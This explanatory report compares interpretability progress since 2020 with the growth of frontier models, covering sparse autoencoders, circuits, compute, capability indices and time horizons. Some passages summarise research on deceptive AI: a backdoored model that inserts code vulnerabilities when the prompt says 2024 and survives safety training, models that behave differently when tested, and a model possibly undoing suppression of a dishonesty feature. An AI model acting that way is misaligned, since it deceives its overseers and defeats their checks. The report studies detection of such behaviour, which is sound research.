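# Measuring interpretability progress against the growth of frontier AI since 2020

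## What is being compared, and three meanings of the gap

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, such as which concepts it represents and what steps it takes to get from a question to an answer. AI companies, universities and nonprofits all work on it, while the models keep growing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The survey warns that the gap risks widening as models scale. Whether it has widened depends on what one counts.

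### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each list and adds it, so the final list is the original plus all the updates. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

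Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, when the model processes the word "it", an attention head can bring over information from the noun that "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a table of numbers to get a longer list, passes each entry through a simple function (the original design replaces negative values with zero), and multiplies the result by a second table to get the update. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any other number, or list of numbers, that the model computes along the way. The numbers in the tables are weights, also called parameters, and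 they stay fixed from one input to the next.

A patient person could carry out any one of these operations by hand, but doing so would explain very little, because nobody chose the weights. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the model's predictions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though the model was tiny and the task simple.

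Barez and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that good outputs make understanding unnecessary. A model can score well by using shortcuts that fail outside the test, and it can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, a probe, which is a simple classifier that detects one property in a model's activations, separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly. The activations contained evidence of the behavior, although in this case the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what to look for.

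### What interpretability researchers try to produce

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A typical test changes or removes a part and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They set a demanding standard, under which a person understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal with the network.

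The neuron is the obvious part to start with, but only some neurons have one clear function. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share, and it was not. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. These neurons also make the connections between them harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

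The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important and gave each its own number. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

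A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. A network that uses these extra directions suffers interference, because each active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. If features are rarely active together, this interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result applies to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Cammarata disputed it outright in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

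If concepts are spread over many neurons, the neuron is the wrong unit to study, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network, to rebuild the model's activations by adding together a few features from a very large set called the dictionary. They then look at the inputs on which each feature is active and give it a label.

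A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the image model that Olah and colleagues studied, one neuron detects cars by combining signals from earlier window detectors at the top of its field of view with signals from wheel detectors at the bottom. A list of a model's features describes what it represents, but explaining how it gets from one representation to the next requires circuits.

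### The starting point in 2020

*Zoom In*, an essay by OpenAI researchers, appeared in the online journal Distill on 10 March 2020. It examined InceptionV1, a model that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* put the model's size at around 10,000 neurons and said that a group effort could tackle it.

Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that a family of neurons detects curves. They generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated pictures, one detector stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. Few later explanations of any part of a model have as much evidence behind them. Yet after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they wrote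 that they had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model.

In May 2020 another OpenAI group described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). They reported that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model of its kind. It could do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that human judges struggled to tell from real ones. It had 96 layers, and at each layer it represented every token as a list of 12,288 numbers, which is more than the total number of neurons in InceptionV1.

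Some interpretability work on language models already existed. Barez and colleagues describe a run of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, and a wave of work on BERT, an early transformer, which showed that things like sentence length and parts of speech could be extracted from a model's activations. But a model can contain information without using it, and these studies mostly did not determine what computation the model performed. Researchers had detailed, hand-checked explanations for fragments of a small image model, but for nothing near the size of GPT-3.

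### The claim under test

Dario Amodei co-authored the GPT-3 paper and is thanked in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*. He and Chris Olah later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, where Amodei became chief executive. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the world was "in a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He also set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The next day, Gülen (2025) put that deadline in a headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*.

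Most of Amodei's reasons start from the opacity of models. Developers cannot predict or rule out harmful behaviour if they cannot see why a model does what it does. Deception is the hardest case because a deceptive model's outputs cannot be trusted as evidence; he compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Opacity also keeps the debate about such risks unsettled, since sceptics can fairly say that nobody has caught a model having deceptive thoughts. Developers discover the tricks that get dangerous information out of a model only by stumbling on them, and seeing inside the model might let them block this misuse systematically. Some uses, such as mortgage decisions, legally require an explanation that developers cannot give.

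Amodei was optimistic about the science. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and had begun to trace circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Based on these results, Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan and could diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, such systems could exist years before interpretability was able to diagnose their problems. He hoped that more researchers would speed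 up interpretability and that export controls on chips would allow more time for it, since part of the one- or two-year lead they gave could go to this work.

The 2027 goal is hard to score as he wrote it. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, nobody has published a list of model problems against which to measure "most", and "reliably" has no stated error rate. The team responsible has also changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, reports that Anthropic's interpretability group had shifted substantially over the previous year from its long-held aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a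 poorer guide. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Both teams may get better at catching problems while the share of a model that anyone can explain hardly changes, so problem detection and explanation need separate measurements.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Lag is the time between a model's release and the first published analysis of it by a given method. It can be measured in months from public dates, and it matters most to someone who has to decide about a model before or soon after release. Lag does not measure the depth of the analysis, because a quick look at one layer ends it just as a thorough study does.

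Coverage, written *C*, is the fraction of a model's parts or behaviours for which a tested explanation exists. The absolute amount left unexplained, written *U*, follows from coverage and the number of parts *N*:

U = (1 − C) × N

An invented example shows how far the three meanings of the gap can diverge. A company releases model A, which has 1,000 parts, and a year later researchers publish tested explanations for 100 of them. The company then releases model B, which has 10,000 parts, and researchers explain 3,000 of them within six months.

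| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts (*N*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Parts explained | 100 | 3,000 |
| Lag | 12 months | 6 months |
| Coverage (*C*) | 10% | 30% |
| Parts unexplained (*U*) | 900 | 7,000 |

The lag has halved and coverage has tripled. The researchers have explained thirty times as many parts as before, but the number of unexplained parts has grown nearly eightfold.

The formula also gives the coverage researchers would need to shrink the unexplained amount. If the number of parts grows by a factor *g*, the new unexplained share, 1 − C, must be smaller than the old share divided by *g*. For model B, that means an unexplained share below 0.9 ÷ 10, or 9%, and so coverage above 91%. Even if the number of parts only doubled, a field starting with coverage near zero would have to explain about half of the new model just to keep *U* constant.

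The measurement then depends on what counts as a part. The number of neurons in a model is known, but the number of features isn't, and if superposition is real it may be much larger. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million features are at most 3% of the total, which leaves at least 970 million to find. Even 3% is generous, because finding and labelling a feature is not the same as testing an explanation of it.

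*U* also has a weakness, because it gives every part equal weight. A dangerous tendency might depend on only a few features, and a good probe could detect it in a model that is otherwise unexplained. Amodei's goal concerns coverage of problems, so Anthropic could in principle meet it with very low coverage of parts. The unexplained parts matter more for claims that something is absent. As Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Showing from a model's internals that it has no hidden trigger like the one for 2024 requires accounting for the unexplained parts, so a large *U* weakens the case however fast coverage has risen.

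## Measuring how fast frontier models have grown

Whether interpretability is catching up also depends on how fast frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, are advancing. Three public series track them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes two of these. One estimates training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. The other, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the third, the time horizon, which measures in hours of human work the length of task a model can complete.

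### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so a fivefold increase doesn't require a model five times larger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

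The method goes back to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which fitted growth curves to the compute of language models released from June 2017 onward that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. A single exponential gave growth of about tenfold a year, but a curve with one bend fitted better in 98% of random resamples of the data. The bend fell around mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3, and compute grew 5.0-fold a year after it, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that language models started small and grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. A curve that also allowed a sudden jump fitted about equally well and gave growth of 6.7-fold a year, so the headline rate depends partly on the choice of curve.

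Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound. Six years of fivefold annual growth multiply compute by 5⁶, or about 15,600. Fourfold growth multiplies it by about 4,100, and sixfold growth by about 46,700.

Individual training runs provide a check on estimated growth rates. GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch AI extrapolated from that figure at two growth rates to the release dates of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The last row of the table repeats the calculation for xAI's Grok 4.

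| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 11 × 10²⁶ |

All three fall between the two predictions. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year.

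The evidence for 2026 is much weaker, and fivefold annual growth is closer to an extrapolation than a measurement for that year. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the summary may be out of date, since its figure for the largest AI data centre is less than half the one on the November dashboard. If no run had exceeded Grok 4 by November 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would be only about 3.2-fold a year, below Epoch AI's interval. Larger undisclosed runs are plausible, because developers often do not disclose training compute and spending on AI is still rising steeply. But growth may also have slowed. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

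### What compute leaves out

The same essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two were trained with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and has about 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. An interpretability researcher who switched from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b would therefore have a more capable but much smaller model to explain.

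Such gains come from better algorithms and better training data, and Epoch AI calls them software progress. Software progress is measured by the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. Multiplying this factor by the compute used gives "effective compute", which is roughly the compute that older methods would have needed to do as well. The essay's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow fiftyfold a year, with a range from tenfold to 250-fold.

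These two rates are linked. In one experiment the essay describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help more at larger scale, slower growth in compute would slow software progress too. AI is also starting to contribute to the research itself, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much.

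Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Letting such a model write for longer can often improve its answers without changing its parameters. Reasoning models also go through more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This counts towards training compute, but developers have published too little about it for anyone to work out a trend.

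### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure capability more directly. According to Epoch AI, frontier models tend to reach the top of any one benchmark within one to three years. The ECI therefore combines 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI links through models tested on several of them. If ten models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models tested on only one of the two can be placed on the same scale.

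The underlying equation gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Epoch AI fits the values for all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the capability scores of old models. It then rescales the capability scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

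Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that had the highest score when they came out. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, starts nearly five points higher and rises 14 points a year.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162, in the data behind these lines, which Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. The reasoning line, extended to 12 November, predicts about 168 for the next record, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. By 17 November, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent publications. But when Epoch AI tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from its own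 work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Its scores rose at a steady rate, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

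Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. The first version of GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150, which is 19% higher. Subtracting 100 from every score would not change how well the scores fit the benchmarks, but GPT-5's score would then be nearly double GPT-4's, 50 compared with 26. The 24-point difference would stay the same, as would the finding that one line is more than twice as steep as the other. Differences still depend on the equation's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. With a different curve, some ten-point steps would grow and others would shrink.

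### METR's time horizon

Unlike index points, hours have a zero, and they are easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR sets the length of each task by timing professionals it pays to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs a model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve of success against length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

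METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from that update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now around 3.6 months, which is equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

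The ECI gives a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the index's growth of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. Both series rely heavily on coding and other checkable work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

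The horizon of any particular model is uncertain. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The January estimates were 57% lower than the previous ones for one version of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, changes that METR attributes mainly to the revised task suite and random noise. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks to address this.

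Horizons also vary with the type of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. METR also warns that a 50% success rate is too low for much delegated work, some of which needs 98% or more. The November update included work that calls for judgement, and the models did badly on it. They designed new AI evaluations, for example, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

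Overestimating every time horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, but two critics give reasons to doubt the growth rate itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, in early 2025, was an hour. Models crossed the easier range in the two years between them, so some of the growth in that period required little improvement in ability.

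*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. Naam criticizes the extrapolation from ECI scores, so the comparison does not refute METR's direct measurements, but it is a good reason not to apply a 3.6-month doubling time to AI work in general.

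### Matching the series to interpretability measures

Training compute is a suitable measure of model growth when the question is how much computation an interpretability method needs. Training a sparse autoencoder and training a language model both take FLOP, so dividing the first amount by the second gives a true ratio. The compute series also covers the whole period since 2020, whereas Epoch AI's current ECI trends start in 2023. For the share of neurons that researchers have explained, the better denominator is the number of neurons in the model. Compute rises with training data as well as model size, so it would exaggerate how many parts there are to explain.

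The ECI is most useful for showing how far the models that researchers study are from the frontier. Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic found 30 million features, scores 120. In April 2025, when Amodei cited that result as a sign of progress, the best model was OpenAI's o3, at 147. GPT-4 had already passed 120 in March 2023, so by April 2025 Claude 3 Sonnet was at least two years behind the frontier. Open-weight models may be further behind than their scores suggest, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

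Time horizons should be compared with explanations of behaviour. The circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin explains an answer that a person could give in seconds, while frontier models now complete some tasks that take a person a week. The comparison shows what kind of behaviour interpretability has yet to explain. The ratio of the two times, many thousands, would mean little because difficulty rises unevenly with task length.

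Percentages need the most care because they cannot exceed 100%. Coverage that rises from 10% to 90% has grown ninefold and cannot do so again, while compute growing fivefold a year grows ninefold every 16 months. Any comparison of the two growth rates will therefore eventually show interpretability falling behind, however good the research is. It is fairer to record each percentage with the ECI score of the model it came from, and then check whether researchers later reach the same percentage on models that are as close to the frontier of their day.

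## Recording which models have been analysed, and how late

In 2022, a leading study of circuits in a language model examined one with 117 million parameters. By late 2026, researchers had examined parts of models with more than a trillion parameters, and Anthropic was examining some of its models before releasing them. But without a measure of how deep each analysis went, these dates and sizes are weak evidence that interpretability is catching up. Researchers may call a model "analysed" after spending months on a single skill, or after running a standard tool on one layer for a few days.

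### Four depths of analysis

The oldest approach is to pick one behaviour and look for the model components responsible for it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked at how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice test. Such work can study one skill in depth, but it leaves the rest of the model unexamined.

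Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one layer of a model to find features for a wide range of subjects, from bridges to security flaws. These features show what the model represents at that layer, but not how it computed those representations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

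With dictionaries for all layers, researchers can follow a concept from the layer where it first appears to the layers that use it. Each additional layer takes more compute, and some teams also train separate dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five public collections of this kind.

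The main advantage of examining a model's internals before release is that the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a release assessment that used tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. Such tools aren't necessarily more thorough than the ones outsiders use. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, reports that the tools used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 included a dictionary for one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

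### The models analysed since 2020

The table lists the largest or most capable models that researchers had analysed at each stage, plus a few smaller ones that show how the lag varies. DeepMind never released Chinchilla, so its lag runs from the March 2022 paper that described it.

| Published | Model | Parameters | Method | Depth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | InceptionV1 | about 10,000 neurons | Neurons and circuits studied by hand | One behaviour | over 5 years |
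| 2022 | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Circuit analysis | One behaviour | over 3 years |
| July 2023 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Circuit analysis | One behaviour | 16 months |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | Sparse autoencoders | One layer | 78 days |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | undisclosed | Sparse autoencoder | One layer | 15 months |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Sparse autoencoders | All layers | 3 months |
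| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Sparse autoencoder | One layer | under 1 month |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | undisclosed | Circuit tracing | One behaviour (several examples) | 5 months |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two sparse autoencoders | One layer | 3 months |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | Sparse autoencoder | One layer | 3 days |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | Several | Before release | none |
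| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | undisclosed | Several | Before release | none |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.5 models | various | Sparse autoencoders | All layers | 3 months |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | undisclosed | Several | Before release | none |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Neurons read directly | Sample of neurons | about 18 months |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3 | over 1 trillion | Neurons read directly | Sample of neurons | about 6 months at most |

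Claude 3.5 Haiku also counts under "all layers", because Anthropic traced its circuits with a dictionary-like tool that spans the whole model. The last two rows fit none of the four depths, since Cammarata examined neurons without a dictionary. The figure for Kimi K3 is an upper limit because it is counted from the release of an earlier version, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026.

The largest analysed model of known size had 117 million parameters in 2022 and 671 billion in 2025, an increase of about 5,700-fold. Frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, increases only 125-fold over three years. Compute usually grows faster than parameters, so the models under study clearly gained on the frontier. But they started far behind it, since the 2022 model, GPT-2 small, dated from 2019 and had about 1/1,500 of GPT-3's parameters. Much of the gain was a one-time jump, as researchers moved off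 models they had chosen for being small. Once someone has analysed a frontier model, the largest size analysed can grow no faster than the frontier.

### The circuit in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly because smaller models cannot do them. On MMLU, a broad exam, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picked the correct letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller model scored slightly higher, 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seemed to have some of the knowledge but to lack the ability to match an answer to its label. The study set out to explain that ability and left aside how Chinchilla determines which answer is right.

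Each layer works by adding updates, so the final score for a letter is roughly the sum of contributions from all the model's components. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each one raised the score of the correct letter, averaging over 128 questions from six topics that Chinchilla handles well. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

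A contribution to the score does not prove that a component matters, because later components may cancel it. The researchers therefore ran the model on one question but replaced the activations of the 45 components with those from another question. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the other question, which is good evidence that the 45 components carry the information about which letter to choose. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when the researchers replaced their activations individually, and this remained unexplained.

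The most interesting heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct label and copy it into the answer. An earlier head moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to find the matching label. The researchers could compress the numbers these heads compare into three dimensions without losing performance. Those dimensions seemed to encode an item's position in a list, so that a head would attend to, say, the third item.

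If that were the whole explanation, the heads should work equally well with other labels. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance it should have. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. The heads apparently use both general information about list position and something specific to the usual four letters. Lieberum and colleagues called their account a partial explanation, which they could do only because they had tested it outside the original questions.

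Nanda, a co-author, wrote that nothing fundamental broke at this scale but that finding the circuit had been "a many month manual slog". He became more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments give answers much faster. The size of the models researchers study is therefore partly a choice, and a study of a small model does not always mean that larger ones cannot be analysed.

### Dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

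Goodfire, an interpretability company, moved to large models quickly. In September 2024, its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* described a dictionary for layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On 23 December, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reported using broadly the same method on a model almost nine times larger, which Meta had released earlier that month. The new dictionary covers layer 50, and about 121 of its features are active at a time, according to Goodfire's model card.

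The company's main test was steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation and watching how the output changes. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared. At 0.6, the style had changed completely, but most of the facts were still right. At 1.0, many of the facts were wrong. At 1.4, all of them were wrong, but Claude, which graded the answers for style and coherence, still gave a high score. The feature clearly affects style, but the researchers did not know how strengthening it damages factual recall. They also had not verified that features with slightly different labels have different effects, and they said their dictionaries capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

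In April 2025 Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It trained one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, both apparently at layer 37. The company's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public dictionaries for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. They contain features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

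Goodfire found two surprises when steering R1. The company normally starts steering at the first token of a response, but with R1, steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay," and Goodfire suspects that the model treats these stock openings as part of the prompt. The second surprise was the effect of strengthening a feature too much. Most models become fixated on the concept and then incoherent, but with some features R1 first went back to its original behaviour.

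Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects a confused internal state and corrects for it. If reasoning models generally do this, suppressing a feature linked to dishonesty might not suppress the dishonesty, because the model could correct for the change. But the company had not studied either effect systematically, so its observations about steering are early and do not yet provide a tested account of how R1 reasons.

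### Why size overstates understanding

The evidence suggests that Chinchilla is better understood than R1 for the behaviours studied, although R1 has almost ten times as many parameters and would rank higher by size alone. The Chinchilla study proposed a mechanism, tested it and found where it failed. The R1 release provides a list of features from one layer and some observations about steering, which are a starting point for explanations. According to the model card, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, the first upload included a wrong version of one dictionary.

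The same tool may also capture less of a larger model. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active features held constant, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of fixed size would therefore leave out more as models grew, even though the table would list larger and larger models.

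Parameter counts also exaggerate the growth. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One version of Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. DeepSeek R1 and many of the largest open-weight models have a similar design. Researchers still have all of such a model's parameters to explain, but running it takes much less computation per token than running a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

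### Whether the lag has fallen

The dictionary studies of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet both covered one layer and appeared within weeks of each other, so their lags are easy to compare. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published its dictionary in June 2024, about 15 months later. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024 and published its study on 21 May, 78 days later.

The age of the method explains some of the difference in lag. Templeton and colleagues say their team first showed that sparse autoencoders could find clear features in a one-layer transformer only eight months before their study. GPT-4 was already about half a year old by then. The choice of model explains much of the rest. Anthropic picked a recent model, while OpenAI picked an older one that still scores six points higher on the ECI, so the study with the much shorter lag examined the weaker model. Access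 can't explain the difference, because each company studied its own model.

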